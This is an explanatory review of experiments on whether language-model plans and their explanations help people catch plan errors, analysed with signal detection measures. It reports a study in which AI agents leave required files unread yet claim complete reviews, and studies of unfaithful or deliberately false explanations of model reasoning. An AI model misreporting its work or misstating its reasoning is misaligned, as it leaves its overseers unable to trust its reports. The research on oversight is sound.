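# Language-model plan explanations and whether users catch plan errors

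## Plans, explanations and how error-catching is measured

In artificial intelligence, a plan is a sequence of actions meant to lead from a starting situation to a goal. Specialised planning programs have long computed such sequences for robots, deliveries and medical schedules. More recently, people have begun asking language models (the text-generating systems behind chat assistants) how to get to a conference or have an appliance repaired. The model usually gives both a plan and a plan explanation, which is text about why the plan is as it is or why it should work. The user then has to decide whether to follow the plan.

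An explanation could help a person decide whether to approve a plan by letting them notice errors in it. It could also just make the plan more convincing. Telling these effects apart takes care, because an explanation that makes people approve more plans will raise their accuracy on good plans and lower it on bad ones.

### A repair plan with three errors

Suppose that Ana's washing machine has broken down. She asks an assistant to arrange a free warranty repair for Thursday, while she is at work. Her front door has a lock that she can open from her phone, through the Wi-Fi at home. The assistant proposes:

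1. Enter the fault code into the manufacturer's online diagnosis service to find out which part has failed.
2. Book a warranty visit for Thursday at 10:00 and name the failed part in the booking.
3. On Thursday, before leaving for work, turn off the electricity at the main switch.
4. At 10:00, unlock the front door from the phone.
5. When the technician has left, lock the door again from the phone.

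The explanation below the plan is that naming the part in advance saves a second visit, turning off the power protects the technician, and the phone-operated lock means Ana doesn't have to take a day off work.

The plan fails in three places. First, the manufacturer has no online diagnosis service. Second, Ana cannot unlock the door from work, because an earlier step turns off the electricity and with it the Wi-Fi. In planning terms, working Wi-Fi is a precondition of unlocking the door, meaning something that must hold before the action can happen. Third, the manufacturer sends technicians under warranty only to customers who have uploaded their receipt, and the plan has no step for uploading it. Any one of these failures would make the plan flawed, which means that it misses its goal, contains a step that nobody can carry out, or breaks one of the user's requirements.

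The explanation still reads well, and its remark about the technician's safety is even a decent reason for the step that locks the technician out.

The errors also differ in what it takes to find them. Ana can spot the Wi-Fi problem just by reading the plan, if she still remembers the main switch when she reaches the lock. She has to look for the diagnosis service to discover that it doesn't exist. The missing receipt is harder to catch because nothing on the page would make her suspicious. She has to know the manufacturer's rule already or think to ask about it. The time and effort a check takes is its verification cost, and much of the theory below depends on it.

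### Computed explanations and written ones

A classical planning program works from a formal description of the task, which lists the objects, the starting situation, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of every action. The program searches for a sequence in which each action's preconditions hold when that action is taken. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared one such program, Fast Downward, with the language model GPT-4o on puzzles in which a robot carries balls between rooms. Fast Downward either returns a correct plan or reports that none exists. GPT-4o can return an incorrect plan, such as one in which the robot leaves room 1 while it is in room 3, or one that ends with a ball in the wrong room.

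Given a description in which the lock needs Wi-Fi and the Wi-Fi needs electricity, a planning program would never turn off the main switch before opening the lock. It can compute explanations from the same description, either by tracing which step supplies what a later step needs or by correcting the user's understanding of the task until the plan makes sense (model reconciliation). However, the plan is guaranteed to work only if the description is complete and accurate. If whoever wrote it forgot the rule about receipts, the program will omit the receipt, and the plan will be useless even though it is formally correct.

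A language model offers no guarantee even of that limited sort. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, put the gap in two parts: nothing ensures that the answer is correct, and nothing ensures that the accompanying text is faithful. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's output. For a plan, this means that the explanation names what the plan in fact depended on. If the assistant included the main switch only because repair guides so often do, then the sentence about protecting the technician is true and still unfaithful. (Experiments on language models bear out that this happens.)

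A valid plan can have an unfaithful explanation, such as an invented rationale, and a faithful explanation can describe how the model arrived at a bad plan.

### Separating discernment from readiness to say yes

In a hypothetical experiment, users judge 100 sound plans and 100 flawed ones. Without an explanation, they accept 60 sound plans and 50 flawed ones. With explanation A, they accept 75 sound plans and 65 flawed ones. With explanation B, they accept 70 sound plans and 35 flawed ones.

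The acceptance rate is the share of all plans that users accept. The false acceptance rate is the share of flawed plans that they accept, which is 50, 65 and 35 percent here. Error detection is the share of flawed plans that they reject, or 50, 35 and 65 percent. A low false acceptance rate alone is little evidence that users can tell flawed plans from sound ones, because someone who rejects every plan has a rate of zero.

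Signal detection theory deals with this. Each plan leaves the user with some impression of soundness, stronger on average for sound plans than for flawed ones, and the user says yes whenever the impression passes a threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of the two kinds of plan, in units of their spread. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and it expresses acceptance bias, the general readiness to say yes. With H for the share of sound plans that users accept and F for the share of flawed ones, the standard formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are:

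d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.75) is about 0.67, and z(0.35) is about −0.39. A negative c means the user leans towards accepting. The formulas assume equal spread for both kinds of plan.

Without an explanation, d′ is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25. With explanation A it is 0.67 − 0.39, or 0.29 using unrounded values, and with explanation B it is 0.52 + 0.39 = 0.91.

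| | Sound plans accepted | Flawed plans accepted | Correct verdicts | d′ | c | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 50 | 55% | 0.25 | −0.13 | 45% |
| Explanation A | 75 | 65 | 55% | 0.29 | −0.53 | 46% |
| Explanation B | 70 | 35 | 67.5% | 0.91 | −0.07 | 33% |

With explanation A, users accept 15 more sound plans and 15 more flawed ones, so they are right exactly as often as before but have a lower threshold for accepting a plan. The tiny rise in d′ is not meaningful in an experiment this small, since each d′ has a standard error of about 0.18 if the 200 judgements are treated as independent. Explanation B more than triples discrimination and leaves the threshold roughly unchanged. A test using only sound plans would still have favoured A, because users accept more of those plans with A than with B.

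The last column shows false trust, which Palod and colleagues define as the share of wrong answers among the answers that a user accepted. It matters in practice because it is the chance that the plan Ana has just approved is a bad one, but it also depends on how many of the plans shown are flawed. If the users of explanation A saw 180 sound and 20 flawed plans, and accepted each kind at the same rate as before, they would accept 135 and 13. False trust would drop from 46 to about 9 percent, though the users would be no better at catching errors.

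At 0 or 100 percent, z has no finite value, and a participant who judges only a handful of plans will often land on one or the other. A common correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so accepting four flawed plans out of four counts as 90 percent. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies this correction to people guessing whether a teammate is human. A shift in bias is not necessarily a mistake, because accepting plans more readily is the better policy if nearly all plans are sound or if wrongly rejecting a plan does more harm than wrongly accepting one.

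Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed treating human oversight of AI in these terms, as the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, have since found something close to the invented explanation A in the laboratory. They gave 290 people sets of sixteen words and asked whether a given theme was present, with simulated AI help that was right 70 percent of the time. Neither accuracy nor overall d′ differed between the groups. But compared with working alone, receiving a recommendation without an explanation lowered the threshold for reporting a theme by 0.19, and receiving one with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept their threshold. Task knowledge was associated with better discrimination but did not protect against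 the shift. The parallel with plans is loose, because a readiness to report a theme is not quite the same as a readiness to accept a plan.

### What people say about their trust

Users' trust in a planner is simpler to ask about than their ability to catch its errors is to test, but the two are different. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues with 30 participants, explanations that revealed whether and why a plan was wrong unsurprisingly raised the average number of correct verdicts from 1.52 to 1.76 out of 2, yet reported trust did not differ significantly. When participants could have the plan revised instead, reported trust tended to rise and correct verdicts tended to fall, though neither change was statistically significant.

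Ratings of the explanation itself are no better a measure of whether users catch errors. Palod and colleagues showed some participants reasoning traces, the intermediate text that a model produces before its answer. When participants rated a trace as helpful, they judged 87 percent of the answers to be correct, and 56 percent of their judgments were right. When they rated it as unhelpful, 67 percent were right. Someone relying on a questionnaire alone would therefore have preferred the traces rated as helpful, although participants judged those answers less accurately. The unhelpful traces had mostly led to wrong answers, so disliking a trace happened to be a good reason to doubt the answer.

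### When explanations should help

The best-known evidence that explanations can persuade without informing comes from AI systems much weaker than today's. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran studies with 1,626 people on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, because with a more accurate AI, people could have improved their results just by agreeing with it. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

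Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy (88 percent against 89 on the beer reviews, for instance). They made people more likely to agree with the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's top choice made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. But on the book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5 percent. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were obvious to people anyway, and that people may then have learned to rely on the AI less.

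The logic questions are the most similar to language-model plans. The researchers wrote a supporting argument for each wrong option that matched the arguments for the right options in tone and length. Ana is in roughly the same situation, because the explanations she reads are equally well written whether or not the plan is good.

The general pattern is less consistent than its fame suggests. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection to data from several such experiments, including those of Bansal and colleagues, covering 16 explanation conditions and about 50,000 decisions. It found no clear overall pattern in how explained advice differed from plain advice, in either discrimination or bias. In the ten datasets with unexplained advice, people were often too reluctant to change their minds, adopting correct advice that contradicted their first judgement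 only 34 percent of the time. An explanation that makes people agree more can therefore help them if the adviser is good.

Fok and Weld argue that the record is mixed because an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the recommendation. Their standard example is a maze. Someone told only that a way out exists must solve the maze or take the claim on faith, while someone shown the path can trace it in seconds. Computer science has a similar class of problems, whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. Highlighting words in a film review doesn't allow this kind of check, because highlighted praise for the opening can be genuine even if the film is bad.

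To support this, Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental results from earlier papers by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's advice. In the five where it did, the person and AI together outperformed either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's advice and confidence score were enough without an explanation. The sorting is suggestive but not decisive, because Fok and Weld did it themselves and already knew the outcomes.

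On this account, faithfulness matters less than it might seem, at least for a single decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and construct the argument afterwards. That argument misdescribes how they reached the answer but may still prove it correct. The complete numerical weights of a large model are completely faithful, but nobody could use them to check a recommendation.

Verifiability also comes in degrees and depends on the claim. If a proposed path through a maze runs through a wall, that path is wrong, but the maze may still have an exit. A valid path to one exit does little to show that it is the nearest of three; Fok and Weld conjecture that people would need the shortest paths to all three. Similarly, Ana can discover that her plan fails by walking through its steps, but she cannot learn that way whether it was the cheapest available.

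In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested how the effort of checking affects reliance on AI, using five maze studies with 731 people. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and accept advice without checking it when the effort outweighs the benefit. Participants had to pick the true exit out of four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, which is the same as the false acceptance rate.

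A highlighted path made no difference to false acceptance in small and medium mazes, where it saved people too little work. It reduced false acceptance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 grids. When the same path appeared in words ("left, up, right"), people did no better than with the suggestion alone. When the display turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, false acceptance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one.

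These results are good evidence that the effort of checking matters, but there are two cautions about applying them to language models. First, the maze explanations always exposed errors, because a wrong suggestion came with a path that visibly ran through a wall. A language model's explanation of a flawed plan need not reveal the flaw. Second, the format that failed, a written list of moves to match against a picture, is worryingly similar to an ordinary plan.

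So there are two expectations to test. If Bansal and colleagues' result carries over, explanations of plans will mostly behave like the invented explanation A. If Fok and Weld are right, explanations that leave checking as hard as before will behave like A, and those that make it easy will behave like B. The paragraph under Ana's plan is of the first kind, because it gives her reasons for the steps but no easier way to check them. A list of what each step needs and where it comes from would be more help in catching the problem with the lock, since "needs the home Wi-Fi" would appear one line below "turn off the electricity". The list would not obviously help with the receipt unless it included the manufacturer's conditions, and an invented diagnosis service on it could look just like a real one.

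## Everyday-assistant plans that users trusted whether or not they were flawed

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment on plans much like Ana's. It analysed how 248 people handled six everyday requests with an AI assistant, including a repair visit for a television. The assistant was an agent, meaning a language model that can operate software tools as well as write text. For each request, the model (OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo) wrote a numbered plan, which the agent then turned into actions in a simulation, so no real money moved.

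The model's plan was correct for three of the requests and flawed for the other three. Two of the four groups could edit each plan before the agent carried it out, and the other two had to use it unchanged. Within each pair, the agent carried out the plan automatically for one group, while the other group approved, corrected or replaced each action. Each group had between 60 and 64 people.

Nobody saw a separate explanation. The plans partly served as explanations, since they spelled out sub-steps, amounts and confirmations. But the experiment is about how convincing a written-out plan is, so it gives only indirect evidence about what an explanation like the paragraph under Ana's plan would add.

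### A currency plan that loses half the order

In one request, a bank customer wants two trades: buy 10,000 euros with dollars, and sell 5,000 dollars for euros. Slightly condensed, the model's plan was:

1. Log in to the account.
   - Get the account ID and password, log in, and confirm that it worked.
2. Carry out the currency trades.
   - Buy euros: get the details (EUR, 10,000), buy them, confirm the purchase.
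   - Sell dollars: get the details (USD, 5,000), check the dollar holdings, sell, confirm the sale.

The plan includes both trades with the right amounts. However, the agent's software turns each main step into exactly one action, and step 2 contains two trades. The agent logged in, bought the euros and stopped, so it never made the sale that the plan's last line was meant to confirm. Splitting step 2 into two main steps would have fixed this.

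He and colleagues call this a grammar error and rate the plan 2 out of 5. Their introductory tutorial covered the format, but someone reading the plan as ordinary English has no reason to object to it.

The other two flaws are similar. In the credit card request, the customer gave only the last five digits of the card, and the plan had no step for looking up the full number. The television plan ended by sending the customer the reservation number, as the customer had asked, but the agent had no tool for this. In the example that He and colleagues print, the agent requested the repair a second time instead. None of the three plans contained an error that a careful reader could find from the text alone, as they could with Ana's lock.

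### Trust in each plan

For each plan, participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted that executing it could provide a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated if the person said yes to a plan with the top rating of 5, or no to a plan with any lower rating. The shares of calibrated answers were:

| Request | Model's plan | Fixed plan, automatic | Fixed plan, supervised | Editable plan, automatic | Editable plan, supervised |
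|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency trades | flawed | 11% | 20% | 13% | 27% |
| Credit card | flawed | 21% | 11% | 20% | 17% |
| Television repair | flawed | 10% | 3% | 10% | 7% |
| Alarm | correct | 94% | 97% | 80% | 90% |
| Flights | correct | 87% | 84% | 90% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan | correct | 81% | 81% | 85% | 75% |
| Average | | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the two groups with a fixed plan, everyone judged the same text, so the figures convert directly: if 11 percent were calibrated on a flawed plan, 89 percent trusted it. Between 79 and 97 percent trusted each flawed plan, and between 81 and 97 percent trusted each correct one. The unweighted means of these group figures are both about 87 percent. (That is arithmetic on the published percentages, not a result that He and colleagues report.)

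The signal detection measure d′ is therefore zero, with a standard error of about 0.12 if we treat the 762 judgements as independent. The criterion c is about −1.14, a much stronger bias towards answering yes than the invented explanation A produced. The averages in the bottom row are consistent with this, since a person who says yes to every fixed plan scores exactly 50 percent.

Across all four groups, the rank correlation between trust in a plan and its quality was 0.056, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The p-value was 0.032, above the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that He and colleagues had set because they were testing several hypotheses. They also report a correlation of 0.723 between plan quality and calibrated trust, and take it to mean that users calibrate their trust better when the plan is good. But this correlation follows almost entirely from how calibrated trust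 is scored. If nearly everyone says they trust the plan, nearly everyone is scored as calibrated on good plans and miscalibrated on bad ones, whether or not they looked for errors.

### What editing changed

He and colleagues expected people who could edit plans to repair the bad ones and to become more critical by doing so. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan.

Editing improved the currency plan somewhat. Its average quality rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in one editing group and 2.4 in the other, and the agent completed both trades in 10 and 13 percent of cases, whereas it never did so with the plan users could not edit. The three correct plans fell from 5.0 to averages between 4.3 and 4.8. Editing harmed the alarm plan most. When people edited it and then let the agent run, the agent carried out the task correctly in 75 percent of cases, compared with 95 percent when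 people could not edit the plan. Even the television plan, which only needed its last step deleted, fell from 3.0 to 2.7 and 2.9. These figures probably make editing look slightly better than it was, because He and colleagues excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans.

Editing didn't improve calibration either. The only significant difference between editors and non-editors was on the alarm plan, where editors did worse. The editors' 13 and 27 percent on the currency plan may include people who repaired it and then rightly trusted it, so those figures don't cleanly measure rejection. Editing also raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and lowered people's confidence in the plans. Similarly, being able to have a plan revised didn't increase correct verdicts in the ball-moving experiment of Chen and colleagues.

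One likely reason is that users needed knowledge the plans didn't contain to repair them. Users could open a list of the agent's tools, but they still had to work out how each step would become an action, which He and colleagues concede was unclear. They used the delete button 394 times, the add button 183 times and the split button, which the currency plan needed, 126 times. One participant found the planning stage hard and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

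He and colleagues conclude that user involvement helps more consistently during execution than during planning. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building secure agents, cites them in recommending that the model plan alone and the user supervise the execution. The study's averages offer little support for this. With a fixed plan, execution was correct in 54 percent of cases when it ran automatically and 53 percent when people supervised it. When people edited the plan, the figure was 56 percent with supervision and 47 percent without. None of the differences among the four conditions was significant. Supervision clearly helped on only one request, the trip to Japan, where it raised correct execution from 6 to 23 percent with a fixed plan.

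The guide's warning against user edits to good plans is better supported. The guide also calls for an expert to approve the plan before anything runs in the highest-risk cases. He et al. didn't test experts, but if a yes from their participants had counted as approval, at least 79 percent would have allowed each flawed plan to run.

### Were people wrong to trust these plans?

The trust question was about the outcome, but the scoring went by the rating of the plan. The two often disagree, as the figures for the fixed-plan groups show (automatic execution first, then supervised):

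| Request | Model's plan | Trusted the plan | Execution was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency trades | flawed | 89%, 80% | 0%, 0% |
| Credit card | flawed | 79%, 89% | 78%, 72% |
| Television repair | flawed | 90%, 97% | 44%, 42% |
| Alarm | correct | 94%, 97% | 95%, 89% |
| Flights | correct | 87%, 84% | 98%, 91% |
| Trip to Japan | correct | 81%, 81% | 6%, 23% |

The credit card plan is the oddest case. According to the appendix, the agent cannot complete the request properly without the full card number, yet it was recorded as executing the request correctly in 78 percent of automatic runs. In that group, 79 percent of people said they trusted the plan. That was a reasonable forecast, but the scoring marked all of them as miscalibrated. The opposite happened with the trip to Japan. Its plan got the top rating, so everyone who trusted it counted as calibrated, but the agent then usually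 picked an itinerary that didn't match the request.

The rating separated the worst plans from the rest but did little to distinguish middling plans from top-rated ones. Plans rated 1 or 2 led to correct execution in 1.8 percent of cases, plans rated 3 or 4 in 59 percent, and plans rated 5 in 66.7 percent.

Scoring by outcome improves participants' results on the credit card plan, but it doesn't show that they could tell working plans from flawed ones. Between 80 and 89 percent trusted the currency plan, which never worked, and 84 to 87 percent trusted the flight plan, which nearly always did. With groups of about 63 people, the standard error on each percentage is roughly 4 or 5 points, so trust in the two plans was practically the same. Anyone can redo the scoring for each participant, because He and colleagues have published their data, code and interfaces as *User Interaction Dataset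 for CHI 2025 paper "Plan-Then-Execute"* (2025).

The currency plan is the clearest of the six cases because both scoring methods agree that the plan was flawed and that, with a fixed plan, the execution always failed. The share of users who caught the problem rose from between 11 and 20 percent when they judged the plan to between 44 and 48 percent when they judged the outcome. This may be because a purchase with no sale after it is easier to notice than a main step with one trade too many. After the execution stage, 52 percent of one group and 56 percent of the other still trusted the outcome.

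### Whether plausible writing was to blame

He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the flawed plans because they looked plausible. Each plan had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user had asked for, and one participant could find no "space for improvement". The researchers offer this only as a potential cause. It may well be right, but their experiment can't show it because all the participants read plans in the same tidy style. Testing whether the style mattered would require showing the same flawed plan in rougher wording, or showing one group just the request and the bare list of actions.

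The results fit less interesting explanations equally well. A reasonable reader may not have been able to see the flaws. For example, users could miss a violation of a rule on how many trades fit into one main step without being misled by polished prose. Fok and Weld's theory would predict poor detection however the model wrote, because the plan text gave users no practical way to check the plan against the agent's tools.

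Users in the fixed-plan groups also lost nothing by saying they trusted a flawed plan, because it went ahead whatever they answered. They were giving an opinion of the plan, not deciding whether to accept it. He and colleagues paid a bonus of five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct execution, but nothing for judging a plan correctly. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when being right paid more, so users might have doubted the plans more if they had been given a real choice with money at stake.

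The result is a little more striking because all three flawed plans were for requests that people in a small pilot study had rated as riskier, while all three correct plans were for less risky ones. In the main experiment, people who saw more risk in a request tended to trust its plan less (a correlation of −0.293). So even people who noticed no flaws should, if anything, have trusted the flawed plans less.

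### Newer models and later experiments

GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, both in writing plans and in carrying them out. Invalid actions during execution accounted for 48.5 percent of the failures on top-rated plans. With fewer flawed plans, false trust would fall even if people were no better at catching errors, but the false acceptance rate could rise if the remaining flaws are subtler.

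Agents built on better models also give unreliable accounts of their own work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9 percent of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 percent of those incomplete runs were misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. The study examined reports written after the work rather than plans made before it, but the misleading reports resemble the promise to confirm a dollar sale that never took place.

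*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), a later experiment, again studies editing. Participants revise initial plans that may contain errors and then produce a final answer, and the experiment measures task success, plan completeness and time. It tests whether people can repair a plan better than it tests whether they would notice a problem unprompted, because being told to revise a plan already gives them a reason to suspect it.

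Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, addressed the problem of invisible flaws. They asked 214 people to review plans by the newer model GPT-4o for writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews, along with the draft that followed from each plan. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error of content: a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant steps. Participants could earn a bonus for good feedback, so they had a reason to look for faults, but their feedback was still less accurate on the three flawed plans than on the two sound ones. A general readiness to accept plans would produce this result, though the tasks also differed in other ways, and one of the sound plans was for a very short warm-up. Because everyone saw the plan, this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reading one either.

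Three of the four groups also had to answer questions about the plan before giving their final verdict. One group said what the AI must have assumed in choosing a step, another said what would happen if the most critical step changed, and a third did both. The assumptions group had the lowest rate of overreliance and the what-if group had the highest, and this was the only significant difference between groups. Neither differed significantly from the group with no questions, although Ghosh and colleagues report that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively.

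A second analysis of feedback accuracy, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, gives the opposite result. In it, the question about assumptions cuts the odds of accurate feedback by more than half compared with no question (odds ratio 0.45), people do better on flawed plans than on sound ones, and the four groups rank in exactly the reverse of their original order. Coding right answers as wrong in the second analysis would produce this reversal, and would mean that the question about assumptions did beat no question. This is a guess, and checking it would require the original data.

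## Explanations for an answer and explanations for and against it

Unlike He and colleagues and Ghosh and colleagues, Palod and colleagues compared people who read an explanation with people who didn't, but they used exam answers instead of plans. Their participants judged a model's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges.

The experiment is still relevant to plans because the participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problem. Ana is in much the same position with the receipt. The results apply less well to flaws that users can recognise from their own circumstances, because an exam answer is right or wrong for everyone.

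### Eight problems, four wrong answers

Palod and colleagues recruited high school graduates and assigned 25 to each of five groups. The answers came from the language model DeepSeek R1. The groups saw:

- **Answer only:** the problem and R1's answer.
- **Trace:** the answer and R1's full reasoning trace.
- **Summary:** the answer and a summary of the trace in under 250 words, written by GPT-4o-mini. Several large AI companies show their users something similar.
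- **Argument for:** the answer and up to 250 words on why it is correct, written by DeepSeek V3.
- **For and against:** the answer and two arguments by DeepSeek V3, one for its being correct and one for its being incorrect, of up to 250 words each.

Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong. Everyone saw the same four problems, plus four chosen at random from a larger pool. Participants earned three dollars plus 25 cents for each correct verdict, so their pay depended on their verdicts, unlike that of the participants who judged the currency plan.

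DeepSeek V3 received only the problem and the answer. For the argument-for group, it had to explain why the answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong. V3 was not given R1's reasoning, so even its arguments for right answers could match that reasoning only by coincidence.

One problem was to integrate x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, and R1 correctly answered π²/4 − 2. The argument for this answer follows the standard method, which uses the symmetry of the limits to remove the exponential and then integrates by parts. The argument against it lists possible mistakes, such as misapplying the symmetry, or getting a sign wrong and arriving at π²/4 + 2, but R1 made none of them. When an answer is wrong, the argument against it might include the actual error, but Palod and colleagues don't report how often it did.

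### Which answers people accepted

The first three columns below are the published results, and the last two follow from them by the formulas for discrimination and bias.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| For and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
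| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

People who saw only the answer did little better than guess. With the argument for the answer, people accepted about 14 more of every 100 correct answers and 4 more of every 100 wrong ones. With the trace, they accepted 15 more of every 100 correct answers and no more wrong ones. Both explanations made people more willing to accept answers, as the invented explanation A did. Taken at face value, the figures also show that both improved discrimination, which A did not. The arguments for and against come closest to the invented explanation B, since they improved discrimination without changing the threshold.

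However, each cell contains only about 100 judgements. The standard error is about 0.18 for each d′ and about 0.26 for the difference between two of them. The largest difference in the d′ column, between the trace and the answer alone, is 1.6 standard errors. The fall in accepted wrong answers from 54.2 to 46.9 percent is about one standard error. Compared with the answer alone, only the increases in accepted *correct* answers with the trace and with the argument for the answer exceed two standard errors, and only just. These estimates treat the judgements as independent, but each person made eight of them and half concerned the same four problems, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

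### The published claims and the published figures

Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that traces and after-the-fact explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with the answer alone. In their results, however, false trust was highest in the answer-only group. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects.

They also say the arguments for and against were the only explanation that lowered false trust below the answer-only level, but all four explanations did. They say it was the only one with which people accepted more correct answers and rejected more wrong ones, but people also did both with the summary and, barely, with the trace (54.0 against 54.2 percent).

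The warning about persuasion has some support. People accepted 66 percent of answers when they read an argument for the answer, and 57 percent when they saw the answer alone. But most of the extra answers they accepted were correct.

An appendix contains significance tests, all of which compare some other group with the for-and-against group. None compares a one-sided explanation with the answer alone, so none of them tests the claim about increased false trust. Two of the results support the arguments for and against:

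- People who read only the argument for had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer (odds ratio 1.73, p = 0.017).
- People who saw only the answer had lower odds of a correct verdict (odds ratio 0.72, p = 0.032).

There are good reasons to doubt both. They are two of fifteen comparisons, with no correction for multiple tests. The intervals for both also include zero in a separate table of effect sizes in the same appendix.

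The regression intervals are also narrower than this amount of data allows. The second result compares two groups of 192 judgements, so the standard error of its log odds ratio cannot be below √(4/192 + 4/192), or about 0.20, but the published interval implies 0.15. The first result compares groups of 96 and 100 judgements, so the minimum is 0.29, but the interval implies 0.23. With the smallest possible standard errors, the p-values would be about 0.055 for the first result and 0.11 for the second. Some approximate methods of fitting such models understate uncertainty, which may have happened here.

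So the arguments for and against may well be the best of the four explanations, but the experiment's results are also compatible with no difference among the four.

### People who knew the answer, and people who liked the explanation

Before seeing R1's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it given time, or could not solve the problem. Their verdicts were correct this often:

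| | Knew it | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Argument for | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| For and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |

People who said they knew the solution did best with no explanation. Fok and Weld's theory would predict this, because these people could check the answer against their own. Seeing arguments against the answer may have led some of them to abandon correct verdicts, but the published percentages are consistent with their having made only 13 judgements with explanations for and against, 8 of them correct.

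The people in the last column are the closest to users who can't check a plan. The argument for the answer helped them least. With it, 53.6 percent of the answers they accepted were wrong, almost the same as with the answer alone (54.3 percent). The figure was 43.9 percent with the trace and 45.9 percent with the arguments for and against.

Participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83 percent of the arguments for, 72 percent of the arguments for and against, 64 percent of the summaries and 56.5 percent of the traces. In other words, they gave the most credit to a text by a model that had never seen R1's reasoning and the least to the reasoning trace itself. (A trace isn't necessarily faithful either, but it is at least text that R1 produced on the way to the answer.)

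An earlier experiment suggests that people are poor at noticing unfaithful explanations when they have nothing to compare them with. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine that they were news reporters using AI assistants to choose headlines. The assistants' responses came in eleven styles, and in two of these the model had been told to give a false account of its reasoning. When people rated responses one at a time, their agreement with "I trust this assistant" averaged close to 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between styles (p = 0.60). They put the false explanations lower when they ranked responses side by side.

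No headline was right or wrong, so Sharma and colleagues measured stated trust rather than the ability to catch errors. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that people trusted all the styles equally. But someone in Ana's position normally reads one explanation at a time, as participants did in the condition where the false explanations did not stand out.

### Explanations with and without sources

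Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that one-sided explanations make people more likely to accept wrong answers, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered half of them wrongly. Its answers came with or without an explanation and with or without three links to sources, and each participant saw all four combinations once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

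The explanations were by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked why the right answer, or the wrong one, was correct. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer. The discrimination and bias figures are again calculated from the published rates:

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
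| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

A negative d′ means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This results from choosing questions on which most people's first guess is wrong, so the differences between rows matter more than the individual values.

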